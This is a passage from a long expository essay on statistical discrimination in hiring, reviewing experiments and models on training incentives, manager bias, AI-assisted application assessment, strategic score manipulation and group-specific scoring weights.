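That second outcome did not appear when each employer considered one applicant at a time. In each group of players, de Haan and colleagues labelled as advantaged the colour whose high scorers employers hired more often. Training rates were 74% for advantaged workers and 71% for disadvantaged workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employers hired nearly every high scorer of either colour.

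The players had no history of unequal treatment to draw on, and employers had seen players of both colours train from the start. The result is therefore better evidence of how often a gap opens between identical groups than of whether an existing gap would close.

### Two applicants for one job

In the other half of the experiment, each employer saw one green and one purple applicant and could hire only one. A small difference in training between the colours matters much more here, because if both applicants score high, the employer does best to hire the one whose colour has trained more often in the past. This discourages applicants of the other colour from training.

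Workers of the two colours trained at different rates, although training costs and test accuracy were the same for both throughout. Over all 50 rounds, 59% of advantaged workers and 51% of disadvantaged workers trained. When both applicants scored high, employers hired the advantaged one 66% of the time and the disadvantaged one 26% of the time; in the second half of the game, those figures were 69% and 19%. In four of the six groups of players, the colour whose workers happened to train slightly less at the start had fallen behind by about the tenth round and never caught up.

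Disadvantaged workers kept training, although in the simplest version of the theory they should have stopped altogether. One reason is that training was still worthwhile for many of them. About 42% of employers seemed to ignore colour, even though this reduced their earnings by roughly a tenth when both applicants scored high. The other employers favoured the advantaged colour when both scored high, but they hired the disadvantaged applicant 87% of the time when that applicant had the better score.

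With that many colour-blind employers, the model predicts that 40% of disadvantaged workers will train. In the second half of the game, 52% did. De Haan and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked being discriminated against and fought back by training more, but this is a guess, since nobody asked the players about their motives.

### Whether people respond to the return

The experiment also allows a rough check of the formula for the return to training, which depends on the gap between the true and false positive rates. De Haan and colleagues report how often employers hired high and low scorers, and these averages can be used to calculate what training was actually worth. Because training costs were spread evenly from 0 to 100, the return in points equals the percentage of workers who should have trained.

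| | Trained workers hired | Untrained workers hired | Return to training | Workers who trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant, advantaged | 81% | 45% | 54 | 74% |
| One applicant, disadvantaged | 77% | 39% | 58 | 71% |
| Two applicants, advantaged | 60% | 23% | 55 | 59% |
| Two applicants, disadvantaged | 40% | 14% | 38 | 51% |

In every row, more people trained than the return justified. Employers hired between a fifth and a quarter of low scorers, which should have cut training to between 54% and 58%. The 74% and 71% who trained are close to the predicted 75%, but that prediction assumes employers reject everyone with a low score.

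Advantaged workers had almost the same return with one applicant as with two, but the share who trained was 15 percentage points lower when they had a competitor. Their chance of getting the job after training also fell, from 81% to 60%. Across all four rows, training rises and falls with that chance more closely than with the return.

Perhaps people deciding whether to train think mostly about their chance of being hired if they do, and less about their chance if they don't. If so, a strict bar would discourage training, as the theory says, but a lenient one would not make people complacent, because it gives those who train the best chance of being hired. Still, I would not put much weight on four averages from twelve groups of players in an experiment designed to test something else. The players could also see how often untrained workers were hired, which real applicants usually can't.

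*Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021) reports that Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) also found participants training more than the return justified, and in their game a computer made the hiring decisions. A wish to be fair to a human employer is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A cost difference that people remember

Dianat and colleagues studied what happens to a gap between groups after its original cause is removed. In their experiment, 268 people at the University of California, Irvine, played as firms and as green or purple workers. For the first ten rounds, training cost purple workers three times as much as green workers, so purple workers could never profit from it. Training then cost everyone the same. After ten more rounds, firms began to receive a subsidy for hiring purple workers, which later ended. Everyone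 could see how often workers of each colour had trained and been hired.

The table gives the share of workers who trained at each stage, for the three versions of the subsidy.

| Stage | 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 200 tokens for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | Green 90%, purple 7% | Green 92%, purple 14% | Green 88%, purple 5% |
| Equal costs | Green 86%, purple 50% | Green 89%, purple 58% | Green 83%, purple 75% |
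| Subsidy | Green 76%, purple 65% | Green 78%, purple 69% | Green 74%, purple 88% |
| After the subsidy | Green 80%, purple 48% | Green 83%, purple 59% | Green 80%, purple 67% |

Equalising the costs closed more than half of the gap in every version. In the first two, though, a gap of over 30 points remained between workers who now faced identical costs. Arrow described this kind of gap, which here came from a real cost difference that had since been removed. A training subsidy that removed D's cost disadvantage might likewise leave D behind for a while, because employers and applicants would still be relying on the old record.

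The hiring subsidy brought more purple workers into training. But the training gap between purple and green workers narrowed partly because green workers' training fell by about ten points, although their own payoffs had not changed. When the subsidy ended, the gap reopened. In the first version, it was 36 points before the subsidy and 32 points after it ended.

Dianat and colleagues asked the firms throughout how likely they thought each worker was to have trained. Hiring without a subsidy was worthwhile if that likelihood was at least two thirds. Under the two short subsidies, the firms' estimates for purple workers reached that threshold in fewer than half of their encounters. The firms had hired these workers for the subsidy, and when it ended they went back to hiring based on their beliefs. Zhu's result that equal opportunity can be withdrawn safely assumes that employers update their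 predictions as the facts change, but these firms were slow to update theirs.

Dianat and colleagues conclude that the longer subsidy had somewhat more lasting effects, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. With the longer subsidy, the training gap was 8 points before the subsidy and 13 points after it, and neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The hiring gap narrowed from 20 points to 8, but only because firms hired green workers less often. They hired purple workers 63% of the time both before and after. There were also no sessions without a subsidy, so we can't tell how the gap would have changed over the same number of rounds without one.

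### Whether a preference makes people complacent

Coate and Loury worried mainly that requiring equal hiring rates would lead members of group D to train less, because they could get the job without training. Experiments have produced evidence for and against this.

In Dianat and colleagues' experiment, purple workers trained 11 to 15 points more while the subsidy was in place. But in a 2013 experiment by Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, which Dianat and colleagues describe, workers trained significantly more after a preference ended than while it was in force.

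The two results are compatible because training benefits workers differently in the two games. In Feltovich and colleagues' game, as in Coate and Loury's model, training helps a worker only by improving the test result, so someone sure of the job has no reason to train. Dianat and colleagues' game has no test. Training raises a hired worker's earnings by 200 tokens and lowers a rejected worker's by 400. It therefore breaks even at a two-thirds chance of being hired and is most profitable when the job is certain.

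Whether a lenient hiring standard discourages training may depend on what happens after hiring. A salesperson who earns more commission by knowing the product has a reason to learn it even if the interview is easy. Coate and Loury's worry applies if the job pays everyone the same and nobody loses it for poor work. Their model fixes the wage, so it leaves out jobs like the salesperson's. Neither de Haan and colleagues nor Dianat and colleagues moved a test threshold from lenient to strict, so their experiments don't directly trace the hump-shaped return to training.

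Purple workers also expected better treatment than the record on their screens suggested. After costs were equalised, firms hired them between 52% and 63% of the time, which is below the break-even point, yet between half and three quarters of them trained.

Much of the related US debate about university admissions is about what happens to students after they are admitted. For example, Dianat and colleagues cite Sander's 2004 study, which reported several negative effects of affirmative action on Black students already in law school. We can't tell from those students' results in law school whether the prospect of a preference had made them study more or less before they applied, which is the response that matters here.

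### What managers' expectations do to effort

An employer's low opinion can also affect people it has already hired. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 French supermarkets over 4,371 working days. About 28% had North African or sub-Saharan African names. A computer set the cashiers' shifts, and they couldn't request particular ones, so their manager on a given day was close to random.

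The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster someone sorts words when North African names, rather than French names, share a side of the screen with words like "incompetent". Glover and colleagues then measured how each cashier's work differed under more and less biased managers, and compared this difference between minority cashiers and the others.

Under a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers were absent about one percentage point more often (the average absence rate was 1.6%). They scanned 0.28 fewer items a minute (the average was 18.5) and took 1.2 seconds longer between customers. They worked about three minutes less on the days they came in, mostly because they were less likely to stay after their shift.

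The small effects on speed add up. On average, minority cashiers served about as many customers as other cashiers. Glover and colleagues estimate that under unbiased managers, minority cashiers served 9% more.

The most likely explanation is that biased managers neglected minority cashiers. In a later survey, minority cashiers did not say that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks, and they were less likely to report that these managers had assigned them cleaning. But they were also less likely to remember the biased managers, and cashiers of every background worked better under managers they remembered. Only half of the cashiers Glover and colleagues tried to survey responded, so this evidence is weaker than the shift records. The bias scores are also imperfect, because a person's score varies a good deal between tests, which probably makes the measured effects too small,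 and because managers took the test on average 17 months after the shifts.

This was a change in the cashiers' effort, not their training. The same cashier worked faster on one day than on another, and Glover and colleagues say that lost skills cannot explain such day-to-day differences. The cashiers had a reason to impress, since the stores offered only 30% to 40% of them a longer contract, but the study has no data on who got one.

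Employers judge a hiring rule by how its recruits turn out, but in these stores even scanning speed, which looks more neutral than a supervisor's rating, depended partly on who was supervising. Software trained on the stores' records would rate minority and majority recruits as equally good, although the minority recruits were better under equal conditions. Glover and colleagues think the chain may already have been making this mistake by holding minority applicants to a higher standard to get the same average performance from both groups.

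### Recruiters and hiring algorithms

In an experiment reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience and asked which candidate they would rather interview. Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by 8 to 15 percentage points.

That estimate covers only the part of the return to training that comes from getting an interview. It probably overstates what a whole group could gain by training, because recruiters had to choose one CV from each pair, and an applicant's advantage from AI skills would shrink if the rival had them too.

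In most cases a certificate added little to simply claiming the skill, but for office assistants without a degree, a university certificate in AI raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points. If the course costs everyone the same, the theory predicts that people without degrees will be especially keen to take it, but Stephany and colleagues did not study whether they are.

Algorithms could change the return on training by judging people more accurately. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with real job applicants, found that an AI assessment predicted their later success in finding work substantially better than human recruiters did. If the tool also better identifies who can do a particular job, it should increase the reward for training, provided applicants know this. The experiment tested the tool's predictions against applicants' later outcomes, but did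 not test whether anyone prepared differently because of the tool.

*Reducing perceptions of discrimination* (2023) is the plan for an online experiment on perceived discrimination with 3,960 workers. It compares assessment by managers with assessment by algorithms, some of which have access to applicants' race and gender. In the earlier experiment that it follows up, about 40% of women and minority men thought they had been discriminated against when a manager knew their demographics, compared with 20% of workers assessed by an algorithm that did not use that information.

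The plan also includes asking rejected workers what test score they think they would have needed. This is close to asking where they believe the hiring threshold is, and that belief should affect a decision to train more than the real threshold does. But the experiment's main outcomes are whether workers perceive discrimination and what pay they would want before being considered again, and workers have no chance to train in between.

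These experiments cover what recruiters reward, how well software predicts, and how applicants view the software. Applying their results to training depends on the laboratory games, where training meant giving up a small sum for one round and the employer was another player or a simple computer rule. Someone deciding whether to spend two years on a qualification has much more at stake and far less information about who gets hired.

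## Applicants who stay away or improve the application instead of the skill

Training takes time and money, and people can respond to a hiring rule in ways that take less of both. Some don't apply, and others make their application look better without getting better at the job. Both responses change who gets hired without changing anyone's skills. An employer that checks its rule only on the applications it receives may mistake the result for fairness or for a difference in skill.

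### Error rates among those who apply

Suppose groups A and D each have 1,000 potential applicants, half of them qualified. Everyone in A applies. In D, 36% of the qualified people stay away, perhaps because they expect an unfair assessment, but only 4% of the unqualified do. The employer hires 75% of qualified applicants and 25% of unqualified ones from each group.

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
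| Qualified people | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 320 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 480 |
| Qualified and hired | 375 | 240 |
| Unqualified and hired | 125 | 120 |
| Hiring rate among applicants | 50% | 45% |
| Share of all qualified people hired | 75% | 48% |

Among applicants, the error rates are equal and the ratio of the hiring rates is 90%, which passes the 80% rule. But a qualified member of D is much less likely to end up in the job. The employer would also conclude that only 40% of D is qualified, because only 40% of D's applicants are. These are the same rates as in the original running example, where D really was less skilled. An employer that responded by paying for training in D would be trying to close a skill gap that does not exist.

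If the pattern continues, it may eventually create that problem. Training raises a person's chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points in A, but by only 24 points on average in D (0.64 × 0.75 − 0.96 × 0.25), because so many trained people in D never apply.

### Who stays away from AI assessment

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, tested whether people apply less often when a language model assesses them. In the study, 1,191 UK residents did a timed addition task and then wrote a short application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. An evaluator would rank the application against three others. Applying paid £16 for first place and nothing otherwise, while not applying paid £4, so applying gave higher average winnings to anyone whose chance of coming first was above one in four. Each participant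 chose whether to apply for each of four kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Human who sees GPT-4o's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o after seeing the human's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 28.8% |

Replacing the human with GPT-4o reduced applications by 3.2 percentage points among men and 4.6 among women. Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that AI deters women more, but in their main analysis they do not test whether the two drops differ. Most of the effect came from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task, and their applications fell by almost the same amount, 4.5 points for men and 4.2 for women.

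The evaluators scored every file, including those of people who did not apply. Human employers rated men's and women's files about equally. GPT-4o rated women's files about 1.4 points higher on a ten-point scale, though the difference was only marginally significant in the reported tests. If anything, women had better prospects with the AI, yet fewer of them applied. In most subgroups, the people who applied had at least as good a chance of winning as those who didn't, so the experiment does not show the pattern in the example above, where D's qualified members stay away more than its unqualified ones.

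*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024), however, reports field experiments in technology recruitment in which AI assessment narrowed the gender gap in completed applications. In some cases it more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants. The paper's survey suggests that women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators.

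The two findings may be compatible. Women in a male-dominated field may expect human recruiters to be biased and therefore apply less often than men, a gap that using AI could close. In the online experiment there was no such gap, since women applied to human employers as often as men did, and hiding applicants' gender made no detectable difference. The field experiments are better evidence about real job seekers, but Irlenbusch and colleagues point out that applicants may have been reacting to what the use of AI suggested about the company.

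How employers describe the algorithm may also affect who applies. Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* describes an experiment by Yakov Bart, Lily Morse and Mike Teodorescu. People who learned that the algorithm ignored race, gender and age thought it was fairer and felt more motivated to apply, and the effect came mostly from women and non-binary people. Telling people that the algorithm ensured equal hiring rates or equal opportunity was either unpopular or made no difference. An employer that disclosed that it used different thresholds to equalise skills might therefore put off some of the people it wanted to attract. But feeling motivated to apply is easier than applying, so the effect on real applications could be smaller.

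Smaller cues can also change who applies. In Del Carpio and Fujiwara's *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023), job ads on a Spanish-language technology platform attracted more women when written in gender-neutral language.

### When the rule itself keeps a group away

A group may stay away even if its members trust the assessment. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models an employer that screens applicants and offers a trial period to those who pass. The trial reveals who is qualified. Candidates do not know whether they are qualified, but they know what share of the people from their group who passed the screening turned out to be qualified. They apply if that share is at least the cost of the trial divided by the value of the job.

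In the original running example, 75% of the people from A who passed were qualified, compared with 67% of those from D. If the trial costs an applicant 70% of what the job is worth, everyone in A applies and nobody in D does, even though the screening has equal error rates. Lowering D's bar until both groups pass at the same rate would reduce the qualified share of those who pass from D further, to 64%. Horowitz and colleagues prove that under equal pass rates, a group applies only if every group with a higher qualification rate does too. With equal error rates, paying D's candidates 5% of the job's value towards the trial would get them to apply again.

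They also prove that if the hiring rule can use group membership, the employer can keep out any group whose qualification rate is below the cost of the trial. Real groups would not respond so uniformly, since people know more about their own ability than their group's average.

Applicants can also reveal something by choosing how an employer assesses them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes an experiment by Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, and used the results to model what happens when employers take an applicant's choice into account.

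Applicants who can choose between an AI and a human interviewer pick the one with whom they expect to look stronger. If the employer ignores this, it hires more people, including more weak ones, so applicants gain and the employer loses. If the employer treats the choice as evidence of ability and applicants don't realise, it hires more accurately, but low-ability applicants lose. Once everyone understands what the choice reveals, the employer and high-ability applicants gain slightly, but low-ability applicants are still worse off than under random assignment. These results compare applicants by ability. If one group preferred human interviewers for some other reason, such as distrust of AI, an employer that took the preference as a sign of weakness would underrate that group.

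### Improving the score without the skill

Strategic manipulation means changing what the employer sees without changing whether one can do the job. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, give the example of SAT preparation courses. These courses teach some of the material, which is training, but they also teach tricks for handling the test's format, which raise students' scores without making them better prepared for college.

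In the model, each applicant has a true score and can spend resources to present a higher one, but members of D must spend more to do so. The employer knows how much each group must spend but has to set one bar for everyone. If there were only one group, the employer could cancel out the manipulation by raising the bar to the highest score a barely qualified applicant could reach. With two groups, a bar that does this for one group usually won't do it for the other.

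Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people with a true score of at least 0.5 are qualified. Members of A can add up to 0.3 to their score, and members of D only up to 0.1. A bar of 0.8 admits exactly the qualified members of A but rejects qualified members of D with true scores below 0.7. Lowering the bar to 0.6 admits exactly the qualified members of D, but also members of A with true scores as low as 0.3. At 0.7, the employer hires all of A's qualified members and a fifth of its unqualified ones, but only four fifths of D's qualified members and none of its unqualified ones.

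Hu and colleagues prove that the errors are in this direction at any threshold a sensible employer would choose. An employer that trusted the presented scores would not notice the errors, because everyone it hired presented a score of at least 0.7 and everyone it rejected presented a lower one.

Subsidizing coaching for members of D can leave them worse off. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the test underrates D, so members of D are qualified if their true score is at least 0.3, while members of A need at least 0.4. Without a subsidy, the employer sets the hiring threshold at about 0.40 and hires every qualified member of D, along with some unqualified members of A.

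If the employer can subsidise D, it does best to pay 44% of D's costs and raise the bar to about 0.55. The higher bar keeps out A's unqualified applicants, and the subsidy allows most of D's qualified applicants to reach it. But the employer now rejects members of D with true scores between 0.30 and 0.35, whom it used to hire. The other members of D are further below the bar than before, and the subsidy doesn't make up for the difference. For someone in D with a true score of 0.35, the cost of reaching the bar rises from 0.47 to 0.99 of the value of the job. The change benefits the employer but nobody in either group.

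Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen, but not that it usually does. An employer could avoid it by continuing to hire the same people after introducing the subsidy. Unlike this subsidy, subsidies for real training can make more people qualified.

### The same reward for training and cheating

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, study a cruder kind of manipulation, in which an unqualified applicant can imitate a qualified one at a fixed cost, for example by hiring someone to sit the test. Cheating raises the applicant's chance of getting the job from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, just as training does. The bar that gives people the strongest reason to train therefore also gives them the strongest reason to cheat. Someone who could train at a cost of 0.4 or cheat at a cost of 0.3 would not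 train, wherever the bar was set.

An employer that expects applicants to train has a reason to move its bar towards the peak of this return, which is at 0.5 in the running example, while one that expects them to cheat has a reason to move it away. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an employer that expects cheating raises the bar for a group if hiring everyone in it would lose money, and lowers the bar if hiring everyone would make money.

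That can badly hurt a less qualified group. The next table keeps qualification rates fixed at 50% in group A and 40% in group D. Cheating costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and a bad hire loses the employer as much as a good hire earns.

| Employer | Bars for A and D | Qualified hired, A and D | Unqualified who cheat, A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores cheating | 0.50 and 0.60 | 75% and 64% | 50% and 48% |
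| Anticipates cheating | 0.50 and 0.83 | 75% and 32% | 50% and 29% |
| Anticipates cheating under equal opportunity | 0.76 and 0.76 | 42% and 42% | 37% and 37% |

The employer that anticipates cheating hires only half as many of D's qualified members, even though none of them cheated. Requiring equal opportunity reverses some of that loss, but fewer of A's qualified members are hired. It also makes both cheating and training more rewarding in D and less rewarding in A.

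Results vary with the fairness rule and the starting point. Zhang and colleagues find that a fairness requirement discourages cheating in both groups under some conditions and may encourage it in both under others. In their simulations with US credit scores, it usually encouraged cheating in one group and discouraged it in the other. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), which models both manipulation and real improvement, finds that fairness constraints can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve and strengthen the advantaged group's. In Coate and Loury's model, requiring equal hiring rates had the same effect when both groups faced lenient bars.

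A rule that satisfies a fairness criterion in testing may violate it in use. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) discusses a result by Estornell and colleagues in which applicants manipulate their scores, and a rule designed to satisfy a criterion such as equal hiring rates then produces a larger gap between groups than a rule with no such requirement. This happens because the advantaged group exploits what it knows about the requirement. However, keeping the requirement secret causes some qualified people to miss out.

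Employers may have better options than secrecy. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) gives an example in which an employer reduces both manipulation and unfairness by changing the weights in its objective, with only a slight loss to itself.

### Applications written and read by AI

Language models have made written applications much easier to improve. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), a study of cover letters on an online work platform, found that an AI writing tool helped weaker writers catch up with stronger ones. That may be fairer to people who work well but write badly, but it also makes a good letter weaker evidence of ability. Employers may then rely on evidence that is harder to fake, which could favour established workers over newcomers. If D has fewer established workers, it would lose from that change even if AI had made its letters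 as good as A's.

Even when applicants all use AI, their scores can depend on which model they choose. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of the models then scored the candidates, making 414,000 evaluations in all. When evaluators saw nothing but the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop for free, scored 0.53 points below. Some evaluators also favoured their own letters.

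The differences were much smaller when evaluators also saw the candidate's CV, with the largest average advantage at 0.12 points. But in the worst pairing of models, about 1.8 of every 25 strong candidates still lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letter. Pagan and colleagues trace the preferences to features such as readability and how closely a letter matches the job advertisement.

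This resembles Hu and colleagues' model, except that applicants differ in their access to a favoured AI model rather than in their money for coaching. If members of D relied more often on free local models, an employer whose software ignored group membership would reject D's qualified applicants more often. Pagan and colleagues did not study which groups use which models, and they defined strong candidates by how closely their CVs matched the job description, so the experiment cannot show how many able workers lose jobs this way.

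AI can also replace the learning that an application is supposed to prove. In Pal and Park's *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026), young researchers either study their field deeply or use AI to produce papers without understanding them. Recruiters see how many papers an applicant has and whether they passed a test of understanding, such as an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and the others fail with probability τ.

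If recruiters will hire someone only after a pass, deep study raises that person's chance of a job from 1 − τ to 1, so the return to deep study is τ times the value of the job. But if papers alone are valuable enough to justify hiring someone, recruiters hire everyone with many papers regardless of their test results, and nobody studies deeply.

If papers alone are not enough, there is always a steady state in which nobody studies deeply and recruiters hire nobody, however much they value understanding, as with group D in the two-score example. Better steady states may also exist. With Pal and Park's example mix of applicants and a test that catches 90% of those who lack understanding, 98% of recruits understand their field if everyone who has the choice studies deeply, and 86% if only those with the highest potential do.

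Pal and Park's model covers only academic hiring and has no demographic groups, but if groups were added, two equally able ones could also end up in different steady states.

### Telling real training from a better-looking application

Suppose an employer changes its hiring rule, and the share of D's applicants who clear a bar of 0.5 rises from 50% to 55%. More people may have trained, but cheating or a change in who applies could also cause this rise. The table assumes that all 1,000 members of D applied at the start and that 500 of them were qualified.

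| What changed in D | Applicants | Share hired | Qualified share of the hired | Qualified people in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50% | 75% | 500 |
| 100 more people trained | 1,000 | 55% | 82% | 600 |
| A fifth of the unqualified cheated | 1,000 | 55% | 68% | 500 |
| A third of the unqualified stayed away | 833 | 55% | 82% | 500 |

The employer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these explanations is right. To detect the cheating, it needs a measure of how its recruits perform on the job, because the share of hires who are qualified falls when applicants cheat and rises when they train. Supervisors' ratings may not be good enough, given how much a biased manager can affect a recruit's work. A supervised work sample would be better if applicants could not rehearse it or hand it to an AI.

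Performance data would still not distinguish training from a change in who applies, because the second and fourth rows have the same percentages. To tell them apart, the employer needs to know how many people could have applied and how skilled they are. It could pay a randomly chosen group of these people to take the work sample whether or not they wanted the job, much as Irlenbusch and colleagues scored the files of people who chose not to apply.

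An employer would still need such a sample even with better assessment tools. In two experiments reported in *Better Together* (2025), candidates shortlisted with the help of AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than candidates shortlisted from their CVs. The evidence comes mainly from early-career technical hiring, where employers learn relatively little from CVs. AI interviews could help an employer choose better from the people who apply, but it would learn nothing about those who stayed away. Applicants may also learn in time to perform well in the interviews without being better at the job. The employer would therefore have to repeat the work sample in both groups after each change to the rule, using new tasks each time.

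## Scoring several skills with group-specific weights

An employer that can adjust only each group's hiring threshold has to give up equal error rates to close a skill gap. If it assesses several skills, it can also choose how much each skill counts for each group. Somerstep and colleagues, who proved the impossibility result for a single threshold, also proved that an employer that assesses enough skills can meet both goals. The groups end up equally skilled, with equal hiring rates, error rates and predictive value.

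### A labour market with several skills

The model builds on *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020), which studies how the weights in a scoring formula affect what people improve. Each applicant has several skills, some trainable and others fixed. The employer scores applicants by multiplying each skill by a weight and adding the results, and it may use different weights for each group. It is more likely to hire applicants with higher scores. Separately, an applicant's chance of being qualified rises with the skills the job needs.

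An applicant who improves a skill by an amount a raises their score by weight × a, at a training cost of (c/2)a², where c depends on the applicant's group. Score minus training cost is highest at a = weight/c, so applicants train twice as much when a skill's weight doubles and half as much when c doubles.

An employer can use the weights on trainable skills, which determine what people learn, to bring the groups' skills together. It can then use the weights on fixed skills, which affect only who gets hired, to correct the hiring and error rates.

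Theorem 3.7 makes this precise under several assumptions. Starting skills follow a normal distribution, with the same spread in both groups and no correlation between skills. Training costs are quadratic, as above, and each trainable skill needs its own kind of training. The only difference between the groups is that either A starts with more of the skills the job needs or training costs A less. Under these assumptions, families of weights achieve both goals. The employer's freedom within these families grows with the number of trainable skills minus two and the number of fixed skills minus two, so the theorem applies only when there are at least two of each. Somerstep and colleagues warn that with too few skills, there may be no suitable weights.

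They expect the result to hold well beyond these assumptions, which they chose mainly for mathematical convenience. A corollary extends the result to employers that see only noisy interview results.

### Four skills

Suppose a laboratory scores applicants for a technician's job on four skills. Applicants can learn to operate the instruments (skill 1) and to speak in public (skill 2), but they cannot change their colour vision (skill 3) or their ear for pitch (skill 4). Only skills 1 and 3 matter for the job, and they matter equally, so productivity is their sum. Both groups start with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every skill. The training cost c is 1 for group A and 2 for group D.

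The employer uses the weights (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) for D. Members of A respond by improving their instrument skills and their public speaking by 0.5 each. Members of D improve their instrument skills by 0.5 and do not improve their public speaking. Average productivity therefore rises by 0.5 in both groups.

For the rest to match, the proof requires four quantities to be equal across groups.

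| Quantity | How to calculate it | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gained by training | Squared weights on skills 1 and 2, divided by c | (0.25 + 0.25)/1 = 0.5 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| Average productivity gained by training | Weight on skill 1, divided by c | 0.5/1 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Spread of scores (variance) | All squared weights | 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 |
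| How closely score follows productivity (covariance) | Weights on skills 1 and 3 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

When the distributions are normal, these four matches give both groups the same joint distribution of scores and productivity. Any hiring rule based on the score alone, including a common bar, then hires the same share of each group and has the same error rates in each. The weights also achieve this if the employer measures every skill with the same amount of random error.

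### Why the rule rewards public speaking

The employer rewards members of A for learning to speak in public, which a technician does not need to do. Under the proof's conditions, a reward of this kind is unavoidable when training costs differ.

Suppose the weights on trainable skills followed productivity in both groups, so that public speaking had zero weight. Both groups have to learn the same amount, and training costs D twice as much, so if the weight on instrument skills is k for A, it must be 2k for D. Training would then raise the average score by k² in A and by (2k)²/2 = 2k² in D. To make up the difference, A must raise its score through another trainable skill, and public speaking is the only one left.

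The same calculation works for any number of skills. If A's weights on trainable skills are k_A times what the job needs and D's are k_D times that, the first two conditions become

k_A²/c_A = k_D²/c_D and k_A/c_A = k_D/c_D.

Dividing the first by the second gives k_A = k_D, which is possible only if c_A = c_D. The only exception is setting both to zero, in which case nobody trains.

The equations also imply that the employer must always misdirect some of the effort of the group with the cheaper training, here A. At least 1 − c_A/c_D of A's spending on training must go to something the job does not need. This share is half in this example, and a fifth if training costs D a quarter more than it costs A. The first condition makes both groups spend the same amount on training, and the second makes them gain the same productivity. Since A could gain that productivity for less, its members have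 to spend the difference on something else.

A similar problem arises if A's advantage is instead higher starting skills. The employer must get D to learn more of what the job requires, while training must add the same amount to the average score in both groups. So the employer again cannot set its weights on trainable skills by productivity alone in both groups.

The score can also meet all four conditions without giving any weight to an ear for pitch. Weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0) for A and (1, 0, 0.25, 0) for D do this, though the score then follows productivity slightly less closely.

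### Who gains and who loses

An employer that ignored group membership and scored only what the job needs could use the weights (1, 0, 1, 0) for everyone. The next table compares that rule with the group-specific rule and with a version of the group-specific rule that doubles every weight.

| Rule | Qualified in A | Qualified in D | Training expense per person in A | Training expense per person in D |
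|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same job-related weights for everyone | 68% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Group-specific weights | 59% | 59% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Group-specific weights, doubled | 68% | 68% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving from the first rule to the second lowers A's skills to D's level. It also reduces the correlation between score and productivity from 1 to 0.87, so the employer loses accuracy. Doubling the weights instead raises D's skills to A's original level, but members of D pay four times as much as under the common rule, and members of A pay twice as much without becoming any better at the job.

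Larger weights raise skills so easily in the model because applicants value every extra point of score equally. Real applicants presumably care about getting the job. In that case, the four conditions would still make the two groups respond alike, but larger weights would soon stop producing more training, because a few more points do little for someone who is almost certain to be hired or almost certain to be rejected.

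*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) shows that people put all their effort into a single feature if training costs rise in proportion to effort instead of ever more steeply. Members of A, for whom instrument skills and public speaking carry the same weight, might then learn only public speaking.

Even if everything works as intended, two people with identical skills can get different decisions. Suppose the bar is 0.75 for everyone. An applicant with a 1 in instrument skills and 0 in everything else scores 0.5 as a member of A and 1 as a member of D, so the employer would hire this person only from D. If the applicant instead has a 1 in colour vision and 0 in everything else, the employer would hire this person only from A. All four applicants, two from each group, would be equally productive.

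Somerstep and colleagues present their approach as a way to remove historical inequality without discriminating against the advantaged group. This holds for the group-level rates they use to define equal treatment, but a rejected applicant or a court might look instead at the weights, which differ by group.

### Finding the weights

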